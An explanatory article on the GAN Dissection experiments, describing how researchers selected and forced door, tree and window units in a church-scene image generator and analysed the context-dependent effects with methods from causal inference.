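# Why switching on the same unit in an image generator adds an object in one place and not in another

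## Units in an image generator and how they are switched on and off

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, and in many systems a text prompt, into a picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) took a generator of church pictures, picked out 20 units closely linked to doors, and forced them on at one place in the scene at a time. Doing this on the front of a building could add a door whose size, material and orientation matched the wall around it. Forcing the same units to the same values in the sky or on a tree added nothing.

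The church generator is one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Training sets two networks against each other. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image, which may be a real photograph x or a generated one, and outputs the probability that it is real. Both networks adjust their weights to move a single quantity, in opposite directions:

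$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term rises when the discriminator gives real photographs a high probability of being real, and the second rises when it gives generated images a low one. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to increase the total and updating the generator to decrease it. Because both networks are differentiable, the gradient of the discriminator's output gives the direction in which to change the generator's weights so that its images score as more real.

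Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game reaches its optimum when generated images follow the same distribution as the photographs and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. In practice, the discriminator can identify generated images so confidently early in training that the second term goes flat and the generator gets almost no signal, so they suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

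The generator and discriminator train on photographs without labels or outlines, so whatever the generator encodes about doors comes from the pressure to match those photographs. Developers discard the discriminator once training ends because it is no longer needed, as Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) note in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. No later step removes a door from the sky in a finished picture, so whatever blocks the door must be in the generator's own weights.

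The unit experiments on GANs date from 2018 to 2020. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, have since largely replaced GANs for general image generation, as *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026) counts GANs among the architectures the field has "largely abandoned", but still considers them practical where time and memory are limited. GANs are convenient for experiments because they make the whole image in a single pass. A diffusion model typically runs its network tens of times per image, so anyone forcing a unit on must also decide at which steps to do it.

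### From a coarse grid to a full picture

Karras and colleagues trained the church model themselves, as one of a family they called Progressive GANs. The training images came from LSUN, a public collection of scene photographs grouped by category. They used 100,000 church pictures and added mirror images to stretch the supply. (The full church set holds a little over 126,000 photographs by the count in *SecureT2I* (2025), a paper on blocking unauthorised edits. The figure of 1.26 million that appears elsewhere looks like a slipped decimal point.)

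The generator starts from 512 random numbers and spreads them over a grid of 4 by 4 cells, with 512 values in each cell. It then alternates two operations. A convolutional layer recomputes the values in each cell from the 3 by 3 block of cells around it, using the same weights everywhere on the grid. An upsampling step then doubles the grid's height and width by copying each cell into a 2 by 2 block. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a version with 15 convolutional layers and an output of 256 by 256 pixels.

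| Layers | Grid | Output pixels per location |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4 × 4 | 64 × 64 |
| 3–4 | 8 × 8 | 32 × 32 |
| 5–6 | 16 × 16 | 16 × 16 |
| 7–8 | 32 × 32 | 8 × 8 |
| 9–10 | 64 × 64 | 4 × 4 |
| 11–12 | 128 × 128 | 2 × 2 |
| 13–14 | 256 × 256 | 1 × 1 |
| 15 | 256 × 256 | the red, green and blue values of one pixel |

Karras and colleagues trained the network in the same order, starting with 4 by 4 pixel images and adding finer layers in stages, so that it learned large-scale structure first and detail later. The existing layers stayed trainable throughout.

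The output of a layer is its *feature map*, a stack of grids with one grid for each *unit*, or channel. A unit applies the same weights at every cell of the grid, or *location*, and has one activation value at each, so an instruction to switch on a unit must also specify where. Layer 4, where the door experiment takes place, has 512 units on an 8 by 8 grid, which makes 32,768 activations in all.

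Each layer-4 location corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the final image, but it also affects pixels outside that patch. Each upsampling step doubles the height and width, in cells, of the region the location affects, and each 3 by 3 convolution extends that region by one cell on each side. By the final image, a single location away from the border can affect a region up to 156 pixels across, which covers more than a third of the picture. Conversely, each output pixel depends on a block of layer-4 locations four or five cells wide. A location's effect is probably strongest near the centre of its region, but what appears at a forced location also depends on its neighbours.

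### Ablation and insertion

Bau and colleagues intervene on a layer by splitting the generator in two after it. The first part, h, turns the random numbers into the layer's feature map, r = h(z). The second part, f, turns the feature map into the image, x = f(r). For layer 4, h comprises layers 1 to 4 and f comprises layers 5 to 15. The image depends on the random numbers only through r, so r must already contain the information that the image will have a door. This leaves open how r encodes that information, and in particular whether a small set of units carries most of it.

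An experimenter then picks a set of units U and a set of locations P. The choice splits the feature map into a forced part, $r_{U,P}$, and an unforced part, $r_{\overline{U,P}}$, which holds the other units at those locations and every unit everywhere else. Three images follow from the same random numbers:

- the original, $x = f(r_{U,P},\, r_{\overline{U,P}})$
- the image after *ablation*, which sets the forced part to zero, $x_a = f(0,\, r_{\overline{U,P}})$
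- the image after *insertion*, which sets the forced part to a constant k, $x_i = f(k,\, r_{\overline{U,P}})$

The constant k holds one value for each forced unit. In the 2018 work, this value is the unit's mean activation at locations where the object appears in the output, weighted by how fully the object covers each location. The 2020 paper more simply sets each unit to the level it exceeds at only 1% of locations. Both rules keep the forced values within the range the units reach in ordinary generation.

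In the door case, U contains 20 units and P contains one location, so an insertion overwrites 20 of the 32,768 activations. The other 492 units at that location and all the units at the other 63 locations keep their values, and the weights do not change. The values in k are the same for wall and sky, and f applies the same weights across the grid, so apart from effects at the image border, the different outcomes must come from the activations that the experimenter did not change.

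Insertion overwrites a unit's activation with k, so the size of the change depends on the previous activation. Door units are presumably close to inactive in the sky, so setting them to k there would change them at least as much as setting them to k at a wall. A smaller change in activation is therefore unlikely to explain why no door appears in the sky.

### Why a generator unit does not detect objects

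Much of the earlier work on single units concerned classifiers, networks that take in a picture and output a category. Bau and colleagues found a unit that responds to airplanes in one such network, although the network's training labels named only types of scene, such as "airfield" and "hangar". This unit can be called a detector because the airplane is already in the picture when the unit activates.

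An image generator produces an image instead of taking one as input. Bau and colleagues give the example of a unit in a kitchen GAN that activates where lampshades appear. The unit activates before the image exists, so it can't be detecting a lampshade in the image. Its activation is one step in the computation that produces the lampshade. A layer-4 unit does take input from layer 3, and it may well respond to information there that already partly specifies a lampshade, but this is different from recognising an object in a picture.

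A unit activates before the object it matches appears in the image, but the match doesn't show that the unit causes the object. For example, Bau and colleagues applied a simple threshold to the peak activation of another unit in the kitchen model, and could predict with 78.2% accuracy whether the finished image would contain a large window. But the generator also produced large windows when that unit stayed inactive, which suggests that other units can produce them too. To tell which units contribute to an object and which only accompany it, researchers have to force units on and off.

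### Counting doors by machine

Each intervention produces a pair of images, which must be compared to see whether a door has appeared. In the 2020 version of the door experiment, Bau and colleagues forced the door units on at every location in 10,000 generated images, for a total of 640,000 insertions. That was too many to check by eye, so they used a segmentation network, a separate network that labels every pixel of an image as "sky", "door" and so on. The change in the number of door pixels measures the effect of an insertion. Counting tree pixels in the same way measures the effect of ablating tree units.

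*Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the segmentation network. It was trained on photographs, not on the generator's output, and it recognizes more than 300 classes of object, as well as object parts and materials. On photographs it labels about 77% of pixels correctly, but its mean intersection over union for objects is only 23.4%. For each class, this measure divides the area where the network's label and the true object overlap by the total area that either covers, then averages the results over all classes. The two figures differ because large, common things such as sky and wall dominate the pixel count, while each rare class counts as much as sky in the average over classes.

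Errors that the segmentation network makes both before and after an edit cancel out of the difference, but errors caused by the edit remain. Bau and colleagues report that the network can mislabel distorted images, finding "sky" and "building" in bedrooms generated by an older GAN. Progressive GANs lessen this problem because their images are more realistic. Even so, "no door" means that the network labelled no new pixels as door, and it could miss a faint or half-formed one.

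### Which layers hold objects

Segmentation can also be used to survey a whole generator. Bau and colleagues compared the places where each unit is most active with the labels in the finished image, and counted a unit as matching a class when the intersection over union exceeded a low threshold, 5% in the 2018 paper. In the first convolutional layer of a GAN trained on living rooms, almost no units matched any object, except two that tended to match the ceiling. In layers 4 to 7, many units matched objects or parts of objects. From layer 10 onwards, units matched materials, edges and colours.

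The kitchen GAN in the 2020 paper shows a similar pattern, with matches peaking at layer 5. Bau and colleagues counted 19 units in that layer specific to objects, 41 to parts, six to colours and one to a material. Their classifier, by contrast, had the most object units in its last convolutional layer.

A check against human judgement suggests that the labels are meaningful, even though the 5% threshold is low and the match is rough for many units. Bau and colleagues had people describe what each of the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room model seemed to pick out. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions agreed on a word. The segmentation method gave a confident label to 154 of those units, and most raters judged the label accurate for 149 of them. Some of the units it could not label responded to things outside its vocabulary, such as the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom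 of some pictures.

Neither layer survey used the church model, but published examples from its layer 4 fit the pattern. The web page for *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) shows unit 365 drawing trees, unit 43 domes, unit 14 grass and unit 276 towers. An insertion at layer 4 acts on units tied to kinds of object, and ten layers of 3 by 3 convolution still have to run before the picture has any colour.

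## How door units are chosen and their effect measured

Bau and colleagues chose the 20 door units in layer 4 differently in their two papers. In 2018 they used gradient descent to learn a weight for every unit and kept the 20 units with the largest weights. In 2020 they kept the 20 units whose activity overlapped most with doors in the finished images. Their project web page presents the 2020 paper as an update of the methods, but the paper also slightly changed the basis for choosing units, from how much they help produce doors to how closely their activity coincides with them.

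### Ranking units by overlap

The overlap score is the intersection over union (IoU) from the layer survey. Bau and colleagues enlarge a unit's 8 by 8 grid of activations to the size of the picture, mark the area where the activation exceeds a threshold, and compare it with the segmented doors, pooling over many images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r^{\uparrow}_{u} > t)\wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r^{\uparrow}_{u} > t)\vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

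Here $r^{\uparrow}_{u}$ is the enlarged activation map of unit u, t is the threshold, and $s_c(x)$ is the area of image x that the segmentation network assigns to class c. The signs ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or", and the bars count pixels. In an invented example, suppose a unit is active over 1,000 pixels, doors cover 800, and the two areas overlap by 300. The union is 1,500 pixels, so the IoU is 0.2. Real scores can be higher. In the 2018 paper, a dining-room unit matches tables at 0.34 and a living-room unit matches sofas at 0.29.

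The score depends on the threshold. In 2018, Bau and colleagues set a separate threshold for each pair of unit and class, using images they kept apart for the purpose:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r^{\uparrow}_{u} > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(r^{\uparrow}_{u} > t,\; s_c(x))}$$

The numerator is the mutual information between two yes-or-no facts about a pixel, namely whether the unit is above the threshold there and whether the pixel belongs to the class. The denominator is the combined uncertainty in the two facts. The best threshold is therefore the one at which the unit's activity is most informative about where doors are, relative to that uncertainty.

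In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues gave each unit a single threshold $t_u$, the level its activation exceeds at only 1% of positions. All units therefore mark the same total area, and their ranking for doors depends on how much of that area lies on doors. The fixed area also limits the score. If a class covers 10% of all pixels, a unit that marks 1% of them can't score above 0.1, even if every pixel it marks belongs to the class. This makes scores for common and rare classes hard to compare, but within a class the limit is the same for every unit, so it doesn't change their order.

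IoU measures only overlap, so a unit that helps to draw the steps or the arch around a door might score fairly high without producing any doors. The ranking also scores units one at a time, but Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on several units together.

### The average causal effect

To measure what a set of units produces, Bau and colleagues borrowed a quantity from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions. They force the set U on at locations P, force it off at the same locations, and compare how much of class c appears there. The *average causal effect* is the mean difference over images and locations:

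$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

As before, $x_i$ is the image after insertion and $x_a$ the image after ablation. Neither is the original image x, and putting the original back in shows that the difference has two parts:

$$s_c(x_i) - s_c(x_a) = [s_c(x_i) - s_c(x)] + [s_c(x) - s_c(x_a)]$$

The first bracket is the amount of door that insertion adds, and the second is the amount that ablation removes. On a blank wall there is no door to remove, so any effect must come from the first bracket. Where a door already exists, the second may account for most of the effect. A set of units could therefore score well because ablating them erases existing doors, even if inserting them adds few new ones. The 2020 door test avoids this ambiguity because Bau and colleagues count only newly created door pixels.

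Doors take up much less of a church picture than buildings do, so the raw effect for doors will usually be smaller. To compare classes, Bau and colleagues divide the segmentation score by the class's average presence in unmodified images. For example, if doors covered 2% of the picture on average, a raw effect of 0.07 would become 3.5, or 3.5 times the usual amount of door.

An experimenter can run the same random numbers through the generator twice, once with the door units on and once with them off, and see both outcomes. Most researchers who estimate causal effects cannot do this. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, use the example of a heart transplant. A patient either receives one or does not, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. Researchers therefore compare groups and can usually estimate only an average effect.

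Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, call the difference between the original and the altered image a unit-level causal effect. "Unit" here has its statistical meaning of one subject in an experiment, in this case one list of random numbers, rather than a channel of a layer. They average the absolute change at each pixel to map where a group of channels affects the picture. This map needs no segmentation network, but it records any visible change, so it can't distinguish a new door from a change in wall colour.

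### Learning a weight for each unit

With a measure of effect in hand, the obvious next step would be to try every set of 20 units and keep the best. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ such sets in a layer of 512. Bau and colleagues instead give every unit u a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1, which sets how far the intervention moves that unit:

$$x'_a = f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\; r_{\overline{P}}\big)$$

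$$x'_i = f\big(\alpha\odot k + (1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\; r_{\overline{P}}\big)$$

Here $r_P$ holds the activations of all 512 units at the chosen locations, $r_{\overline{P}}$ holds the activations everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies each unit by its own weight. A unit with weight 0 keeps its activation in both images. A weight of 1 sets the activation to zero in the ablated image and to the unit's value in k in the inserted image. A weight of 0.3 moves the activation three tenths of the way toward those values.

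This turns a choice among sets into a smooth problem, which gradient descent can handle. The quantity to minimise is

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \big(-\delta_{\alpha\to c} + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2\big)$$

where $\delta_{\alpha\to c}$ is the average causal effect of the partial intervention. The second term is an L2 penalty, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much it counts. Without a penalty, nothing would discourage large weights on units that add very little. The procedure runs as follows:

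1. Start each unit's weight at its IoU for doors divided by the highest IoU of any unit, so that the best-matching unit starts at 1.
2. Draw a batch of generated images and a location in each, and produce the partly ablated and partly inserted versions.
3. Segment both versions and compute the difference in door presence.
4. Adjust the 512 weights to reduce the loss, and clamp any weight that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
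5. After many batches, keep the 20 largest weights and set the other 492 to zero.

Bau and colleagues added the penalty because they wanted a minimal set of units. An L2 penalty is not especially good at producing one because it shrinks weights less as they approach zero. It tends to leave many small weights instead of a few large ones, so much of the selection comes from keeping only 20 units. Bau and colleagues fixed that number by convention so that they could compare classes and models on equal terms, and it is not an estimate of how many units a door requires.

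The penalty does give the weights a useful meaning. If the descent settles at an optimum, every weight strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$\frac{\partial \delta_{\alpha\to c}}{\partial \alpha_u} = \lambda\,\frac{\alpha_u}{\lVert\alpha\rVert_2}$$

The left side is the marginal effect of turning unit u up slightly while the other units stay at their learned settings. Units with larger weights therefore have larger marginal effects. Because the other units are already partly on, the method can give weight to a unit that contributes only in combination with them, which an IoU ranking would miss.

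The 2018 paper compares the two rankings for trees by plotting the effect of ablating more and more units from each list. For doors, the 2018 experiment uses the learned ranking and the 2020 experiment uses IoU. The two sets of 20 "door units" may overlap heavily, since the learned weights start from IoU, but they need not be identical.

### Two settings for the constant k

Written out, with $w_p(x)$ as the share of location p that a door covers in image x, the weighted mean that Bau and colleagues used for k in 2018 is

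$$k_u = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sum_p w_p(x)\, r_{u,p}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sum_p w_p(x)\big]}$$

In an invented example, a door fills one location, where the unit's activation is 4, and covers a quarter of another, where the activation is 1. The mean weighted by door coverage is (4 + 0.25) / 1.25 = 3.4, close to the activation at the location the door fills. Locations without any door have weight zero, so they don't affect the mean.

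The 2020 value is $t_u$, the same level that Bau and colleagues used to compute IoU. It depends only on the unit, so a unit in both the door set and the window set would have the same value for both, whereas under the 2018 rule it would have a different k for each.

Forcing door units to their mean level at doors and forcing them to their top-1% level are two different treatments, and their effects may differ in size even for identical units. Hernán and Robins make a similar point about aspirin, whose effect is meaningless until someone specifies the dose, the schedule and the alternative. Both papers on door units still report that doors appear on buildings and almost never in the sky, so the broad pattern does not seem to depend on which level is used.

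Both rules also set each unit separately, so every forced value may be ordinary for its own unit even if the generator seldom or never produces that combination of 20 values. Besserve and colleagues avoid this within the forced group by copying the values of all its channels from a second generated image, where they occurred together. The combination with the rest of the layer can still be new. Besserve and colleagues warn that some interventions lead to images outside the range the generator would produce by itself, for instance when a large forced value saturates neurons in later layers.

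### Where the search looks for doors

The formula for the average causal effect runs over all locations, but the search for door units did not sample them evenly. A supplement to the 2018 paper explains why. In church scenes, most of the sky, grass and trees are places where a door will not appear, and batches full of such locations would teach the optimisation very little. Bau and colleagues therefore drew training locations from two groups in equal numbers:

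- locations where the image already contains a door, which ablation might remove;
- locations without a door where one would appear if all 512 units were set to k.

The second group includes a location only if a door appears there under the strongest version of the intervention, in which none of the location's original activations remain. The search therefore selected the 20 units with the largest effect at places where a door is possible. It did not test for units that could put a door in the sky, so another intervention on layer 4 might succeed there even though these 20 units fail.

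How much this weakens the door result depends on what the screening excluded. It excluded locations where forcing all 512 units to k had already failed. A smaller set seems unlikely to succeed there with the same k, because forcing every unit also erases whatever marks the location as sky. The network is not linear, though, so a smaller set could still work. More plausible ways to get a door into the sky are to use different values of k or to intervene on several neighbouring locations at once, but the search did not include either.

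Some locations evidently fail to produce a door even when all 512 units there are overwritten. Otherwise, every location without a door would pass the screening, and there would be no reason to screen. Where the test fails, the obstacle can't be the other 492 units at that location, because the test overwrites them too. The remaining possible causes are the surrounding locations and the location's position on the grid.

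The IoU method has no screening step, but it also favours units associated with doors. A unit scores well if it is active where doors occur and inactive elsewhere, so the ranking does not measure what the unit would do if it were forced on in the sky.

For evaluation, Bau and colleagues went back to uniform sampling, testing insertion at single locations drawn evenly from the grid. They tested ablation over the whole image at once. The tests therefore differ in how many locations they change, as well as in whether they switch units on or off. Neighbouring locations affect each other's pixels, so the effect of changing all 64 locations together may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

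### Effects that depend on the place

Averaging over all locations mixes places where door units work with places where they don't. A *conditional effect* is the same difference averaged only over locations of one kind v, such as sky or wall:

$$\delta_{U\to c\,\mid\,v} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\big[s_c(x_i) - s_c(x_a)\,\big|\,V = v\big]$$

The average causal effect is the mean of the conditional effects, weighted by the share of locations of each kind. The following numbers are invented, and the effect is the increase in the share of a location that a door covers.

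| Kind of location | Share of locations | Conditional effect | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky or tree | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Wall | 30% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Window | 10% | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| All | 100% | | 0.07 |

The average effect of 0.07 is higher than the effect in sky and trees and lower than the effect in walls and windows. Windows make up a tenth of the locations but account for more than half of the total effect.

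The average also changes with the mix of scenes. If the same generator made closer views of its churches, with 20% sky or tree, 60% wall and 20% window, the average would double to 0.14 even though door units worked exactly as before. Leaving sky and trees out of the search would also raise the average, from 0.07 under uniform sampling to 0.175. Hernán and Robins make the general point that a treatment's average effect depends on the composition of the population.

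For this reason, the results of the door experiment are reported by context. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the 2018 work, describes the bar chart of these results as average effects of insertion, conditioned on the class of object at the location. The class has to come from the image before the insertion, because sorting by the altered image would put every successful insertion under "door" and leave only failures under "wall".

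Conditional effects are still averages, so an effect of 0.10 on walls could mean that every wall location gains a small amount of door, or that one in ten gains a full door and the others gain nothing. An average of zero can also conceal effects that cancel out. In one example from Hernán and Robins, a transplant changes the outcome for 12 of 20 patients, but the average effect is zero because it saves six and kills six. Effects can't cancel this way across patches of sky that contain no door with the units off, because the amount of door there can't fall below zero. If the average effect over such patches is exactly zero, the effect is zero in each of them.

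### Effect modification and interaction

When the effect of a treatment varies with another variable, epidemiologists call that variable an *effect modifier*. In the invented table, the kind of location modifies the effect of door units. Hernán and Robins add that whether a variable counts as an effect modifier can depend on whether one measures effects as differences or as ratios. Differences are the practical choice for doors because a patch of sky has no door with the units on or off, so the ratio would be zero divided by zero.

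An effect modifier can be a stand-in for whatever actually changes the effect. Hernán and Robins imagine a transplant that works better for Greeks than for Romans because Greek hospitals have better surgeons. Nationality modifies the effect, but better surgery in Rome would remove the difference. "Sky" may be a similar stand-in. The segmentation network assigns this label to finished pixels, while the later layers of the generator receive activations, not the label. The label is associated with many things that might matter, including the other units at the location, the activations at neighbouring locations, and a position near the top of the picture.

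*On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (VanderWeele, 2009) separates two claims that people often confuse. Effect modification means that one intervention has different effects in groups that already exist. Interaction involves two interventions, where the effect of the first depends on the setting of the second. In VanderWeele's example, the effect of a drug for high blood pressure depends on a patient's genes. Hair colour is associated with those genes, so the drug's effect may differ between patients with different hair colours, but dyeing a patient's hair will not change it. Two treatments can also interact when the effect of one does not differ between existing groups, because the influence of a third variable happens to cancel the difference.

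The bar chart for doors shows effect modification, meaning that the effect of the door units varies with the background. Bau and colleagues force the door units on and off but do not change the sky and walls. Hernán and Robins show that effect modification and interaction coincide if the second variable is assigned at random. The background in a generated church is not, because the random numbers that put sky at a location also determine what lies around it.

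Testing for interaction would take four images from the same random numbers. Let $Y_{e,q}$ be the amount of door at a location, where e is 1 with the door units on and 0 with them off, and q is 1 if the experimenter sets the context to wall and 0 if to sky. Door units and context interact, on the scale of differences, if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{1,1}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{0,1}] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y_{1,0}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{0,0}]$$

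Context is easier to control in a generator than in most experimental subjects, because the experimenter can overwrite any activation in the layer. The experimenter could set the context to wall by copying activations from a wall in another image, either for the other 492 units at the location, for the neighbouring locations, or for both. Comparing the results would show which part of the context determines whether a door appears.

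## What happened when objects were inserted and removed in different scenes

In 2018, Bau and colleagues switched on the 20 door units at single locations in generated church scenes. Doors appeared on all five example buildings, but nothing appeared at most locations in the scenes. In 2020, they ran the test at every location of 10,000 images, using door units picked by a different method, and doors appeared in the same kinds of places.

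### Where doors appear

Both papers chart the effect for each object class. Their text compares the classes but does not give numerical values for the bars.

| Object at the location | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Window | A door can appear, and this is one of the best places | Doors appear most easily here |
| Brick | A door can appear, and this is one of the best places | Not mentioned separately |
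| Building | A door can appear | Doors appear easily |
| Tree | No door | Almost never a door |
| Sky | No door | Almost never a door |

The brick and building rows overlap because most of the brick in a church picture is part of a building. The window row is more informative, because a window would be no better than a blank wall if all that mattered was whether a location lay on a building. In their short 2019 account, Bau and colleagues also single out an existing window as a particularly good place for a door.

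Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), adds grass to the list of places where door units have no effect. A location's height in the picture could explain why doors don't appear in the sky, but it is unlikely to explain all the failures, because grass lies low in the picture and trees often stand at the same height as church walls.

Adding a door to sky or trees was "not possible" in the 2018 paper and "nearly impossible" in the 2020 paper, after 640,000 insertions. A test of that size is more likely to turn up a rare exception, which need not be a door hanging in the air. An insertion in the sky beside a tower could add a few door pixels to the tower, because each layer-4 location also affects pixels outside its own patch. The segmentation network also makes mistakes, which may explain some of the exceptions.

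The two papers' results agree despite different door units and forced values, but this agreement is weak evidence about image generators in general because both tests used a church model of the same design, trained on the same photographs, and counted doors with the same segmentation network.

### How an inserted door fits its building

The same forced values produced different doors at different locations. In the 2018 examples, each new door matches the building around it in size, orientation, material and style. On their web page, Bau and colleagues contrast a heavy door facing left, added to a big stone wall, with a small curtain door facing right, added to a little hut.

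The 2020 paper illustrates the same thing with four insertions, at two locations in each of two images. Three produce doors, all different, and the fourth, on a tree, produces none. Bau and colleagues say the door's exact position also varies with the scene. This is possible because a layer-4 location is so coarse that later layers can shift a door sideways or lower it to the foot of a wall.

The context must account for these differences, and it can evidently supply a door's style by itself, since the doors still match their buildings when the door units are forced to constant values. In ordinary generation, the units' activations vary from one door to the next, and that variation may well affect how a door looks too.

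In 2018, Bau and colleagues also switched on the same tree units at new locations, and the resulting trees looked different to suit their surroundings. They also built GANPaint, an interactive tool in which a user picks an object and brushes over part of a generated picture. The program then switches on 20 units for that object throughout the brushed area. In one example, the user paints a dome onto a church, and the dome replaces the steeple.

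The user in that example only switched on dome units, yet the steeple disappeared. Something similar happens when a door replaces a window. Switching on units can therefore displace an object that was already on a building, although the same kind of intervention in the sky leaves the picture unchanged.

### Larger doors and altered windows

Some of the measured effect comes from enlarging doors that were already there. One of the five buildings in the 2018 examples had a small door before the insertion, and forcing the door units on made it bigger. The segmentation network then labels more pixels as door, just as it does when a door appears on a blank wall.

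The 2020 test counts newly created door pixels, which can belong to a new door or to the edges of an old one. A wall location near an existing door might therefore score well in the bar charts only because that door grew. Counting separate doors before and after each insertion would distinguish the two cases, although a new door that touched an old one would still be hard to tell from an enlarged one.

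Windows raise a related problem because a tall church window has much the same outline as a door. A modest change to the picture might make the segmentation network label the window as a door, which could inflate the effect for windows compared with plain walls. This is unlikely to account for the whole effect, because Bau and colleagues describe inserted doors with materials and orientations of their own. But the window result depends more on the network's labelling than the sky result does, since few patches of sky look like a door.

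### Removing trees

In the 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues switched off sets of 5, 10 and 20 tree units throughout church scenes. The more units they switched off, the fewer trees remained, while the buildings stayed in place.

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units whose activity best matched trees. This cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The images had fewer trees, and those that remained were smaller. Bau and colleagues reported that the pictures looked about as realistic as before and that other objects did not change.

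Setting the 20 units to zero everywhere in the image removed just over half of the tree pixels, so these units do a great deal to produce trees. The other 492 units in the layer must be enough to produce the trees that remained.

Another 2018 experiment suggests that the loss of trees depends on which units are ablated, not just on disturbing the network. Bau and colleagues ablated 20 of the layer-4 units that were most active in visibly flawed bedroom images. They measured realism by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and is lower when the two are closer. Ablating the 20 flaw-related units reduced the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters judged the altered image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time when the flaw-related units were ablated,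 and 49.9% of the time when random units were. Since losing 20 random units had little effect on the bedroom images, the church generator probably would not lose half its trees that way.

### Buildings behind the trees

Where a tree disappeared, the church behind it appeared, with walls and windows that had not been in the original picture. Bau and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the generator has learned a structured model of the scene that goes beyond visible pixels. On their account, the generator computes details of the building that a tree then covers, and ablating the tree units uncovers them. In his thesis, Bau calls this especially surprising because training compared only visible pixels, so it never directly rewarded the generator for computing what stood behind a tree.

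Alternatively, once the tree units are set to zero, the later layers may fill the gap by continuing the wall from either side. The generator would then be producing the revealed wall in response to the ablation, and would not necessarily have computed it beforehand.

The ablated image is a fixed function of the unforced activations in layer 4, so whatever determines the revealed wall must already be in those activations. It may be at the tree's own location, in units that represent a building behind the tree, which would support the idea of a hidden building. It may instead be only at neighbouring locations where the wall was already visible, in which case the later layers need only be able to extend a pattern.

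Ablating the tree units alone cannot show whether information about the building was stored at the tree's location or later layers filled it in from the surroundings, and both could be partly true. An experimenter could test this by also replacing the activations around the tree with those from a different church, while leaving the other units at the tree's location unchanged. If the same window still appeared where the tree had been, the information was probably stored there. If the wall changed to match the new surroundings, the later layers were probably filling it in. In both cases, the generator can draw a plausible building in place of a tree without further instruction.

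### Conference rooms and bedrooms

Some objects are harder to remove than others. For a GAN trained on conference rooms, Bau and colleagues found a set of 20 units for each of five kinds of object: people, curtains, windows, tables and chairs. They ablated one set at a time in 1,000 generated images and measured the share of the object's pixels that disappeared.

The ablation removed most of the generator's output of people, curtains and windows. It made tables and chairs smaller and less dense but rarely eliminated them. This generator has separate units for heads and bodies, so a set of 20 units presumably has to include both kinds to erase a whole person.

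The same object can also be easy to remove from one kind of scene and hard to remove from another. Bau and colleagues tested removing windows in five generators, each trained on one type of scene: conference rooms, churches, kitchens, living rooms or bedrooms. Each generator has its own units, so they selected 20 window units separately for each. Windows disappeared cleanly from conference rooms but were harder to remove from the other scenes. In bedrooms, they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms.

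Where windows were hard to remove, the ablation made them smaller or fewer, or replaced them with visually similar objects such as paintings. A window that turns into a painting counts as a removal because the segmentation network no longer labels those pixels as window, but much of the original remains, including a framed rectangle on the wall. In that case, the window units seem to determine what the rectangle is, while other activations still produce something of that shape.

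### Choice or redundancy

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned a low "level of choice" about including it. Chairs more or less define a conference room, so the training photographs would include few conference rooms without them, whereas a person or a curtain is optional. They also point out that modern building codes require bedrooms to have a window, and suggest that the generator has learned this pattern.

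A building code may require windows in bedrooms, but the generator learned from photographs, so it could learn only how often windows appear in pictures of bedrooms. That frequency might be high, but the code doesn't establish it, since many of the photographs may have been taken facing away from the window. Bau and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, based on a small number of objects and scenes. Someone could test it by running the segmentation network on the training photographs, counting how often each object appears in each kind of scene, and checking whether the most common objects are the hardest to ablate.

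A simpler explanation for why some sofas remain is that ablating 20 units is too few. The number is a convention, and many objects have more than 20 matching units. Bau and colleagues counted 65 units that match sofas in layer 4 of the living-room GAN, and 31 that match tables or parts of tables in layer 3 of the dining-room GAN. Ablating 20 of the sofa units leaves 45 in place, so some sofas could remain even without a special rule about sofas.

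Another sign of this redundancy is that the kitchen generator made some large windows while unit 314 in layer 5, which matches parts of windows, stayed inactive. The 2020 paper tested how well the unit's peak activation predicts large windows, using 800 images where a window covers more than 5% of the picture and 800 where none does. With a threshold of 8.03, the predictions were 78.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and were wrong for around 350 images.

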